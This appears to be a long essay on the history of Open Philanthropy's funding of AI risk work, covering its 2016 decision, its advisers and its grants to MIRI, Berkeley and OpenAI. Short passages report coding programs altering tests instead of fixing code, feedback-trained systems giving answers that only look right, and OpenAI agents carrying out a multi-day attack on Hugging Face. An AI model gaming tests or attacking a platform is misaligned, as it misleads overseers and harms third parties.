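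Bioethicists also changed medical education. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Dewey hoped AI would have a similar group of specialists, ready when decisions had to be made. But American doctors had largely neglected medical ethics. In Europe, according to a history Muehlhauser quotes, medical societies kept their authority over the subject, and bioethicists had much less influence.

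Two other fields did worse: cryonics, which preserves dead bodies at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology, the attempt to build machines from individual molecules. Supporters of both promoted their ideas to the public before they had done much scientific work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Muehlhauser thought the hostility that followed had plausibly stunted both fields' growth. His investigations were quick, and he chose cases partly because good sources were available, so his cases are a poor guide to how often field-building fails.

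They do suggest that field-building is a weak fallback, and should count against a cause, when an established profession will take over the subject anyway or when the newcomers are likely to antagonise the scientists they need to recruit. Technical work on AI looked fairly promising by this standard, because machine learning departments already contained people with the right skills. Policy work was harder, and Dewey, who could find no natural academic home for it, said that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field".

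### The danger of doing harm

A funder could also make the problem worse. Karnofsky believed attempts to draw attention to AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage. Such coverage could lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks. If Open Philanthropy promoted research without enough advice from leading researchers, it could also make people take the subject less seriously. He therefore wanted technical experts to be closely involved in choosing grants and staff to keep the benefits of AI in mind when they spoke in public.

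In 2015 GiveWell thought it would be premature to campaign for regulation, because people did not understand the risks or the policy options well. But it guessed that supporting the field would make unwarranted regulation less likely. Careful study of policy might lead governments to regulate only where necessary, and politicians might feel less need to act if they saw computer scientists working on safety.

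By 2016 Karnofsky was more worried about policy grants. He thought that regulating AI at that point would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, since it could slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also thought that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract as much attention as they could. He still saw a case for funding independent analysis, because there was already enough publicity to make hasty regulation a real danger. That summer, as MIRI noted, the White House asked the public for information on "safety and control issues for AI".

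Karnofsky was willing to support institutions that would decide whether and when governments should act, even if they argued against regulation for the foreseeable future. His caution about regulation is hard to reconcile with his case for early research. If good safety research takes decades to develop, good laws and experienced regulators may take years as well, and a government that waits for clear evidence of danger could be too late. However, a bad law can do harm for as long as it remains in force, whereas a failed research project wastes money. Governments have since begun to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages.

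### The agenda in later systems

In 2017 Dewey said that tractability looked higher than before, because staff had found it easier than expected to agree with AI researchers on projects that both considered worthwhile. This was encouraging for a funder who wanted to start research, but it was not evidence that the research would reduce the risk.

Researchers were still using the 2016 list eight years later, though they no longer thought it was enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the five problems to real cases and looks for aspects that existing frameworks do not adequately cover. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses the list beside a broader one from 2022, which also covers monitoring AI systems and the safety of their wider surroundings, including cybersecurity.

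Several of these problems are now familiar in products. Chat assistants sometimes give false answers with complete confidence, which is a failure of calibration. Programs that write code sometimes alter the tests instead of fixing the code, much as the cleaning robot might hide a mess. Scalable oversight is also a problem, because people struggle to check everything a system does during hours of independent work. Amodei and colleagues had written mostly about robots and game-playing agents, so seeing these failures in chat assistants and coding programs is good evidence that the problems were general.

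The clearest case for early research is learning from human feedback. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested training a model to predict the reward a person would give, so that a system could learn from a small amount of human judgment. In 2017 the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a paper in which a system learned from people's ratings of its behaviour. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked on both papers, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano during the first. Companies later used the same basic method to turn language models into chat assistants.

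This is strong evidence against the claim that future AI would be too different for early work to matter, but weaker evidence against the claim that others would have done the work anyway. Human feedback made the assistants much more useful, so companies had a strong commercial reason to develop it. Researchers who expected safety to be solved along the way would have predicted this. Formal verification, which Karnofsky had also listed, has had far less effect on these products. Amodei and colleagues had noted in 2016 that engineers had formally verified the American aircraft collision avoidance system, but that such verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

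Learning from feedback also leaves one of the original problems unsolved. A person's rating is only a stand-in for what they would think after checking the answer carefully, so a system that learns to earn high ratings may learn to give answers that only look right. The more difficult the question, the harder this is for the person to notice.

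## The judgments behind the 2016 decision

Karnofsky wanted to put more into AI risk than into any other cause, although he rated it lower on tractability than on the other two criteria. On 6 May 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, then still legally part of GiveWell, announced that it would make AI a major priority that year. It was mainly committing senior staff time. Karnofsky was unsure whether he would find any very large grants to make in 2016 and wanted to prepare for later years. He planned to formally review progress after about a year and reconsider how senior staff spent their time.

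A week earlier, in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky (2016) had written that Daniel Dewey would work on AI full-time, and that Karnofsky himself and Nick Beckstead, who had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, would each spend significant time on it. Only six people had spent most of their time on Open Philanthropy at the start of 2015, and the team had roughly doubled since, so the three were a large share of its senior staff. Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare and biosecurity, but set no such target for AI.

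Open Philanthropy was limited more by staff than by money. Hiring could not fix this quickly, because managers worked intensively with new employees before giving them more independence, so new hires took up managers' time before they saved any.

For this reason Karnofsky usually preferred causes with "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate and recommend quickly. He saw few in AI, which made him hesitate. In March 2015 a shortage of work had counted against hiring a specialist for labor mobility, land use reform or AI. By September, after studying the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, staff thought interest in AI risk was growing fast enough to need a full-time person, and they hired Dewey as a contractor. In 2016 the shortage of ready grants became a reason for senior staff to spend more time on AI, because staff would have to help create grant opportunities. They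 planned to work out with their advisers which technical problems mattered most, and then offer substantial funding for work on them. Karnofsky thought the cause was important enough to justify the effort.

A year later, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* reported about $11 million in AI grants, the smallest total of the four main focus areas. Biosecurity had a little over $21 million, criminal justice reform about $20 million and farm animal welfare about $15 million. He could not yet point to any tangible impact from the AI work but still found the cause highly promising. Dewey said in 2017 that the AI work was taking up a lot of senior staff time.

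Karnofsky had expected "major opportunity costs", but he wrote in the review that staff had not cut or suspended any other top-priority work. Other work probably still suffered. Open Philanthropy had set no goal for scientific research in 2016, partly because it was giving its senior generalists' time to AI. Staff also spent less time than planned on improving their cost-effectiveness estimates, and that year they did not publish a promised summary of the history of philanthropy. The focus on AI may not explain all of this, since separating from GiveWell also took longer than expected.

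### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky justified the decision partly by a principle he called "hits-based giving", which he had described in a post published by Open Philanthropy on 4 April 2016, a month earlier. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for a large share of the good that philanthropy does, so a funder should accept many failures to find them. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough.

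One of Karnofsky's historical examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's research on farming in poor countries, which many people believe started the Green Revolution. Another was Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that such examples provide little evidence about how many similar bets failed, but noted that these donors would probably have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields before they succeeded.

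Karnofsky kept importance, neglectedness and tractability as Open Philanthropy's key criteria because he thought each made a hit more likely. Weak evidence now counted less against a cause, because good evidence usually takes years of well-funded work to produce. A funder who insists on it will therefore mostly support ideas that others have already explored, and miss the neglected ones. He suggested judging importance by how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals. He also thought that goals often prove more achievable than they first appear, so a funder should sometimes pursue one that seems nearly impossible. By this reasoning, a cause with very high stakes could qualify even if nobody could show that work on it would succeed. GiveWell Labs had been open to long shots since 2011, so this was mostly a fuller defence of an existing policy.

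The approach is safest when a funder makes many independent bets. If ten grants each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that they all fail is 35%, but with 50 grants it drops to about 0.5%. AI grants are much less independent. If early safety research turns out to be useless for later systems, most of the technical grants will fail together, however many there are. Open Philanthropy's main protection against this was its work on other causes, such as criminal justice reform, which did not depend on any forecast about AI.

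It was also unclear how often such bets succeed. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 for someone to do it. Karnofsky regarded AI as a cause with a very long time horizon, so any answer for AI would be slow to arrive.

Karnofsky also wanted few people involved in each decision. He thought a compromise among many people would probably be reasonable but was unlikely to have an extraordinary upside, because the best ideas might depend on knowledge that is hard to convey. In the long run he hoped to leave most choices to the staff who knew each cause best. But in 2016 every grant still needed approval from him and Cari Tuna, so his opinion of AI mattered a lot.

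### Karnofsky's change of mind

In September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate on AI risk, and that this was "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's taking up the cause. In a longer account for Open Philanthropy, he described how his views had changed on AI, the effective altruism community, and what makes an idea promising.

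He had accepted since 2007 that AI might be among the most important developments in history, and that a powerful AI would not necessarily share human values. He hesitated mainly because experts were silent on the subject, which he thought might mean they had good counterarguments. He began to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI.

The most dramatic change came in 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though more carefully stated. He would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received much praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Friends told Karnofsky that many of its points were new to their colleagues. He also saw no AI researcher use his 2012 argument about tools and agents.

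Karnofsky had thought that researchers were quiet about AI risk because they had a strong reply to the arguments for it. The response to Superintelligence was a reasonable test of this view, since such a widely discussed book should have drawn out that reply. But busy researchers may not bother to answer a popular book, and Karnofsky learned of many reactions only through friends. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference then convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

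He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, because the risks combined technical and social questions and did not correspond to any recognisable near-term problem. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about the risks more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. If no field has the relevant expertise, a lack of support from AI researchers is only weak evidence against the cause, and their support is also weaker evidence for it, including their signatures on the open letter that had helped change his mind.

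Karnofsky's opinion of the effective altruism community had also improved. When he met some of its future members in 2007, he liked that they explained exactly why they believed things, but they had few achievements and often drew sweeping conclusions from short arguments. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", for example, concluded in about five pages that utilitarians should aim above all to reduce existential risk. Karnofsky's friends found such arguments crazy but hard to refute. He suspected that he took the community too seriously because its members communicated the way he did.

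By 2016 he considered the community the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. Several of its organisations had lasted longer and seemed better run than he had expected, and he was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman's reasoning. Farm animal welfare and biosecurity, which the community favoured, had also done well on Open Philanthropy's three criteria. Above all, he now saw AI risk as an important issue that the community had noticed early.

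The third change concerned what Karnofsky called "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again. He had once been pessimistic about almost any project without them, and work on AI risk was a particularly clear example, since nobody can practise on a catastrophe that has not happened. Reading history made him more hopeful. He was impressed by Bell Labs, which produced great value from long-term research with little competition, and by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to reach views far ahead of his time, such as support for abolishing slavery and for women's equal rights.

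Bentham is a doubtful example, because people are more likely to remember unusual thinkers whose ideas were later accepted. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by checking whether famous scientists had made serious mistakes outside their own subjects. He found some, but fewer than he had expected. He did this reading informally, mostly in his own time, and did not keep good records. He still thought that much of the effective altruism community gave feedback loops too little weight.

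Karnofsky acknowledged that the three changes had influenced one another. The case for AI risk raised his opinion of effective altruists, which in turn made him more inclined to trust their arguments about AI. He therefore risked counting some of the same evidence twice. But the response to *Superintelligence* came largely from outside the community, so the reasoning was not entirely circular.

He described his change of mind as gradual and driven mostly by new observations, and could not point to a single logical mistake he had suddenly noticed. He did not think his earlier views had been careless, and said he would not necessarily consider someone unreasonable for still holding them. But he hoped to recognise the next cause of this kind faster, by investigating strange-sounding ideas sooner and being less ready to assume that experts had good reasons for ignoring them.

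### The conversations with AI researchers

In the months before the decision, staff sought feedback on their views and plans from AI researchers they did not already know well, particularly critics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by 6 May. Karnofsky reported that they had met fewer strong sceptics than expected and that most researchers who had a view were broadly supportive. Staff spoke to "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers, but a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

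Two of the 25 conversations were with strong sceptics, or 8%. If four of the ten missing conversations would also have been with strong sceptics, the share would rise to 6 out of 35, or 17%. If all ten would have been, it would rise to 34%. The missing conversations could therefore have greatly raised the share of strong sceptics, but not to a majority of the people staff approached.

The 35 people were not a random sample of AI researchers either. Staff looked for critics, which should have produced more sceptics than a random sample would, but they reached many of these people through their own networks, which may have led them towards sympathetic researchers. Some may also have been polite to a funder that was planning to spend money in their field. Because the conversations were confidential, outsiders cannot check what anyone said.

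A greater difficulty is that one good objection would matter more than 20 friendly replies. Karnofsky had spent years wondering whether AI experts knew of a decisive argument against working on these risks, and the people who declined to talk may have been among the most likely to have one. They may also have been busy, or thought the subject too silly to discuss. Most of the researchers who did talk had not thought much about the risks, so their support is better evidence of how the field would receive Open Philanthropy's plans than of the danger itself. This was still useful, because Karnofsky was worried about antagonising researchers. He said the conversations had made him only slightly more positive, which seems about right.

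The conversations also came late. Open Philanthropy had already hired Dewey and announced its plans for AI on 29 April, so staff were largely testing a decision they had nearly made. Open Philanthropy (2016) made one discussion with an outsider public, posting notes dated 20 April of a conversation with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a few general insights could let a single AI overtake everyone else within days or weeks.

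### Advisers and friends

Among his reservations, Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber", in which his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced what staff already believed. Four researchers had influenced several parts of the argument. Dario Amodei had been helping since GiveWell argued in 2011 against taking expected values literally. By its August 2015 report on AI, Open Philanthropy counted him and Jacob Steinhardt as scientific advisers. They and Chris Olah were Karnofsky's main advisers on the forecast. Karnofsky did not name Paul Christiano in that group, but his list of useful technical problems included several related to an approach from Christiano's blog. All four then co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Karnofsky recommended as evidence that the cause was tractable.

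Karnofsky was open about how much he took on trust. To accept the forecast, he had to trust that his advisers were among the stronger researchers in their fields, would notice important discoveries elsewhere, and were accurately reporting which opinions were common among AI researchers. He had come to trust them through extensive contact. He could think of no way for an outsider to reach the same view except by building similar relationships or becoming a technical expert.

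The staff working on AI had close ties to the same community. Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. Beckstead shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky thought changes in his social circle had played a relatively minor part in changing his mind. He also saw such connections as an advantage, because they helped Open Philanthropy consult both AI researchers and the people who had thought most about the risks.

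In reply to the echo-chamber worry, he argued that a funder looking for hits will often back ideas that most people reject, and that the people best able to advise on those ideas will often be friends who share its outlook. If he refused their advice, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most and might miss the few projects that would do most of the good. He proposed instead that staff tell decision-makers about their relationships, look for the best counterarguments, try to understand the main issues themselves, and ask colleagues who had no such ties.

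This is a good reason to tolerate some risk of an echo chamber, but it does not help funders tell whether they are in one. A brilliant unpopular idea and a mistaken one can both have few supporters, thin evidence and many critics. Karnofsky distinguished hits-based giving from arrogance partly by whether people admit uncertainty, study objections and treat others honestly. A group can do all of this and still share a mistaken assumption. Outside criticism might reveal the mistake, but in 2016 few people outside the group had examined the risks closely enough to provide it.

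### How much the criteria decided

Staff applied the criteria when they began looking at catastrophic risks, and included AI because the stakes seemed high and few philanthropists seemed to be paying attention to it. They already knew the arguments that AI risk was important, so they began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had not engaged with those arguments. By March 2015 they considered the risk from AI as high as biosecurity risks.

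The criteria also slowed Karnofsky down. By early 2015 he was convinced that the danger was real, but he suspected that whatever had persuaded him had also persuaded other funders, and that the cause was no longer neglected. He did not make AI a major priority until more than a year later. In the meantime, staff studied the Future of Life Institute's applicants, and Dewey surveyed who was working on what in the field.

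But staff could not use the criteria to judge how soon transformative AI might arrive or whether early research would help. The judgments that made AI a top priority were largely about these two questions and came mostly from long conversations with people Karnofsky trusted. By Karnofsky's account, the stakes alone would have been enough to make AI a focus area, but these advisers' views on timing helped make it the largest commitment of 2016.

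The June 2014 disagreement also shows how much the assessment of AI depended on who was judging. Berger and Karnofsky applied the same criteria to much the same public evidence, yet Karnofsky found AI substantially more promising. They differed mainly over how to interpret the experts' lack of concern, and the criteria included no rule for that.

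## The grants that followed

Open Philanthropy made its first grant on AI risk in August 2015, nine months before it called the cause a major priority. The table lists that grant and three later ones. These four grants account for most of the money Open Philanthropy gave to the cause up to March 2017.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | August 2015 | $1,186,000 | Projects of one to three years |
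| MIRI | August 2016 | $500,000 | One year |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | Five years |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30,000,000 | Three years |

### Adding to Musk's programme

Open Philanthropy added to Elon Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute partly to fund more research and partly because staff feared that talented academics whose proposals went unfunded would lose interest in AI safety.

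Open Philanthropy's money was also easier to use than Musk's. His gift came in equal yearly instalments, so funding shorter projects would have left some of it unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant could cover those projects, and its staff persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

Staff noticed that working so closely with a grantee created conflicting incentives. The institute had reason to tell them about weak proposals because it was their partner, but it was also asking them for money and so had reason to make the programme look good. They felt that it had not always drawn their attention to problems.

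In its 2017 review, Coefficient Giving estimated that about eight of the 37 winning projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. After a year, six of these seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Dario Amodei, who sat on the review panel, had argued for 11 proposals that staff thought would otherwise have failed in the first round. Ten advanced and four won grants.

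The programme as a whole had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and its grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. But the programme would have gone ahead without Open Philanthropy, so staff thought their money had probably added little to these totals. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

### MIRI

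Four years after Karnofsky declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000. Staff had found MIRI's research so hard to judge that they set up a special review. For the review, MIRI chose five of its best recent results, all from its main research programme, "Agent Foundations", which was highly theoretical.

Four of the results concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, a program that has no time to calculate the billionth digit of pi might give each possible digit a 10% chance. The fifth concerned how a system can reason reliably about programs similar to itself.

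The reviewers were four advisers (Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt), seven outside computer science professors and an outside graduate student. Daniel Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one of them admired the paper on self-reasoning. Together, the results were about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

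The advisers also doubted that the work would help much even if it succeeded, and strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This objection was serious because Karnofsky's case for the cause relied heavily on the chance that transformative AI would arrive that soon.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion, even if its research had made real progress. If MIRI was right, an unfavourable review was weak evidence that the research was poor. But the prediction also made MIRI's work harder to test, because it gave MIRI a way to explain away the most likely criticism in advance.

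Open Philanthropy had several reasons to give MIRI something anyway. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when hardly anyone else did, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its work. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about that work. As early as 2001, MIRI had described in detail the problem of giving machines human values. Open Philanthropy's staff also thought a field with few researchers could use people who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods. Part of the grant was thanks for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

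Staff thought they could defend any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. They chose $500,000 partly to signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. The amount was also similar to what they expected to give stronger academic researchers. One of their reservations was that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of AI risk. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

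In October 2017 Open Philanthropy replaced this with $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the amount it had turned down in 2016. The main reason was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", a result on logical uncertainty. The outside reviewers in 2016 had not seen this result, because MIRI had not yet written it up. Staff were also less worried about the signal a large grant would send, since they had by then made several others in the field.

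Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left staff sceptical. One enthusiastic expert would not normally outweigh them, and a funder that keeps looking for a favourable reviewer is likely to find one eventually. But under hits-based giving, staff needed only a reasonable chance that the research would prove extremely valuable, and an expert's enthusiasm is better evidence of this than a lukewarm average opinion. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years.

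### A centre at Berkeley

The grant to Stuart Russell's new Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, was easier to justify. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks of AI. Staff hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science and give curious researchers somewhere to learn about it. The centre planned to study how machines could infer human values from text and video, and how they should handle loosely defined ideas such as "health".

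Staff also cited early findings from Luke Muehlhauser's research on field-building that successful funders had very often paid for academic centres. Unsuccessful funders may have done so just as often.

There was better evidence that Russell needed the money. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of this was committed. Staff understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding, and they knew of no one else likely to provide it soon.

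They also recorded a forecast as an experiment in checking their own judgment. They gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one relevant adviser would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant came to only about $1.1 million a year, so the centre would need other donors to spend that much. A few dozen such forecasts can show whether a forecaster is any good, but one is not enough because a 50% forecast fits success and failure equally well.

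In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant that now totals $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate.

### OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy for help with safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed something larger, a grant of $10 million a year for three years that OpenAI could spend as it liked. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

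Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the grant would fund. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on making AI do what people want, careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Staff thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the only organisations that clearly had leading researchers, did advanced work, and explicitly aimed to build transformative AI. They expected that, if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety.

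They also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead. A close relationship with a leading laboratory would let them respond to whatever happened, whereas a grant for one line of research would be useful only in certain futures. This reasoning followed from Karnofsky's 2016 argument that the early scenario deserved the most attention, but it also moved Open Philanthropy from supporting research on the risks to supporting an AI developer. At the time, most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI.

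The two organisations had disagreed about how to reduce the risks. At its launch, OpenAI had emphasised distributing AI widely, while staff at Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By 2017 the staff knew of no clear disagreement, and they hoped the two organisations' different starting points would lead to useful discussions.

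Amodei and Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, and both shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these relationships on the grant page and said it had consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations as well as its advisers.

Open Philanthropy had relied on its technical advisers to identify the leading AI groups, and two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, which received the grant. Disclosing these ties let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgment but could not make it independent. The choice was still sound in one respect, because OpenAI became one of the most important companies in the field, as staff had predicted.

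Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the two organisations were really exchanging approval. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if the money was not important to OpenAI, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety venture.

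The $30 million grant was 3% of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI had announced, but about 22% of the roughly $135 million that the nonprofit reported raising, which is hard to call nominal. Hoffman's point about approval, however, does not depend on the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy knew that its grants could signal approval, since it had limited its first grant to MIRI partly to avoid the endorsement that a larger one would imply. In this case, it hoped the signal would help by making safety research look more respectable.

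Karnofsky did get a position of some influence. When Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI named Karnofsky as one of four remaining directors. It is much harder to tell whether he changed anything. Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years to assess whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, but it does not seem to have published one. Directors often exert influence by asking questions in private, and outsiders cannot know what the board would have done without him.

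### From $7.5 million to over $1 billion a year

By September 2016, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million to reduce AI risk, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The first three grants in the table add up to $7.2 million, so the $7.5 million must include the full five-year Berkeley grant, counted when it was awarded rather than as it was spent.

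Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* reported that Open Philanthropy's total giving to AI risk had passed $110 million by March 2019. Half of this was a $55 million grant to create the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. That grant and the OpenAI grant together made up about three-quarters of the total.

The Georgetown centre was a response to the gap in policy work that Karnofsky had described in 2016. Muehlhauser told Inside Philanthropy that staff had noticed a lot of demand in Washington for advice on AI. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, who had worked for the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, had the idea for it. Muehlhauser still considered tractability much less certain than importance or neglectedness. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* gives a historical example of timely policy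 research. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two American foundations paid for an influential study of how to keep its nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands.

Before it changed its name, Open Philanthropy gave a later total of more than $370 million for over 240 grants, on an undated page. More recent figures are yearly. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation reported commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field:

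| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| 2026, expected | Over $1 billion |

The commitments for 2024, 2025 and August 2026 add up to $871 million. This is a minimum for the period since the start of 2024, because it leaves out every other month of 2026. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put technical safety research alone at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

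The organisation now also decides much faster. In 2016 it spent months and consulted 12 reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000. In 2026 it took 12 days from its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. Coefficient Giving said it was moving quickly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before other donors' money arrives.

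### Dividing money between worldviews

By the end of 2016, Open Philanthropy had dedicated staff and grantees for AI, and it had to decide what share of its money the cause should get in the long run. In December it set out a principle it called "worldview diversification". A worldview, in this sense, is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Someone who gives great weight to people who may live thousands of years from now will tend to favour work on catastrophic risks. Someone who focuses on people alive today will tend to favour global health, though factory farming may seem more urgent if they also give animals a lot of weight.

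Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks there is a 20% chance that the distant future should count as much as the present. If so, a dollar spent on AI risk does 1,000 units of good; if not, it does none. A dollar spent on bednets does one unit either way. The expected value per dollar is 200 units for AI risk and one for bednets, so a donor who maximised expected value would spend everything on AI risk. Under worldview diversification, the donor might instead set aside $20 million for causes that protect the future and $80 million for other causes, and look for the best grants within each budget.

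This resembles the cluster thinking that GiveWell had defended in 2014, because it limits how much one uncertain argument can affect the whole portfolio. It also makes sense if the best opportunities in each field run out as spending grows, and the first $20 million does much more good than the last. A funder with experienced staff in several fields can also redirect its grants more easily if it changes its mind about ethics.

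The principle made it less important to compare AI risk with very different causes, as Karnofsky had done with American policy in May 2016. Once each worldview had its own budget, AI risk competed mainly with causes such as biosecurity, which protected the same future people. But staff still had to choose the size of each budget, and they could not use the three criteria or any formula to determine how much the distant future matters.

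The arrangement did keep Open Philanthropy from putting all its money into AI on the basis of the strongest argument for it. By 2019, Open Philanthropy had given more than $327 million to global health and development, about three times its total for AI. Coefficient Giving still faced some direct trade-offs between worldviews in 2026, but they had become less pressing because nearly every fund's budget was growing.

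### What the money achieved

The clearest results of the grants are new organisations. Russell would probably not have opened his centre in 2016 without the grant, and Open Philanthropy also paid to establish the Georgetown centre. More recently, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant yet, for Resolution. This new organisation, led by Geoffrey Irving, will research alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

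In 2019 Open Philanthropy also gave $250,000 to a student-run project in California that grew into ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for safety researchers. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

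That figure comes from MATS, and Berger disclosed that his wife now works there. It also doesn't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway. MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, so its fellows are probably able and determined enough to have other routes into the field. If 80 of 100 alumni work on safety and 50 of those 80 would have done so without the programme, it added 30 people to the field. The other 50 may still do better work because of their training.

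None of this proves that the grants have made a catastrophe less likely. In his letter, Berger listed among the organisation's biggest successes more than 100,000 lives saved in global health and more than three billion farm animals' lives improved. For AI, he described the effort rather than its effect on the risk, writing that the grants had "jumpstarted the field" and supported important researchers. This was probably the most he could say, because nobody can count the catastrophes that grants prevented.

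More direct evidence would be a case where people the grants funded found or fixed a dangerous failure. Work by Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving supports, comes fairly close. In 2026 its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had carried out a multi-day attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Independent researchers were therefore ready to examine a serious incident at a leading company, but they began after the attack and needed OpenAI's invitation.

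### Whether the grants did harm

Some critics believe Open Philanthropy increased the risk from AI by funding OpenAI. The grant gave general support to a laboratory that worked mostly on making AI more capable, so some of the money probably paid for faster progress. Karnofsky has since accepted that, other things being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. Open Philanthropy wrote at length about its reservations over the much smaller grants to MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, but its page about OpenAI did not discuss this danger.

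In the grant's defence, OpenAI had already existed for more than a year and had other donors. Without the $30 million, it might have looked for outside investors sooner, and they might have cared less about safety. However, research on new kinds of AI is unpredictable, and a laboratory that can afford more experiments is more likely to get the result that attracts the next investor. The grant could have helped OpenAI in this way even though it was small compared with what OpenAI raised later. Nobody can say how much it helped, and any loss of time has to be weighed against whatever Karnofsky achieved on the board, which is just as hard to measure.

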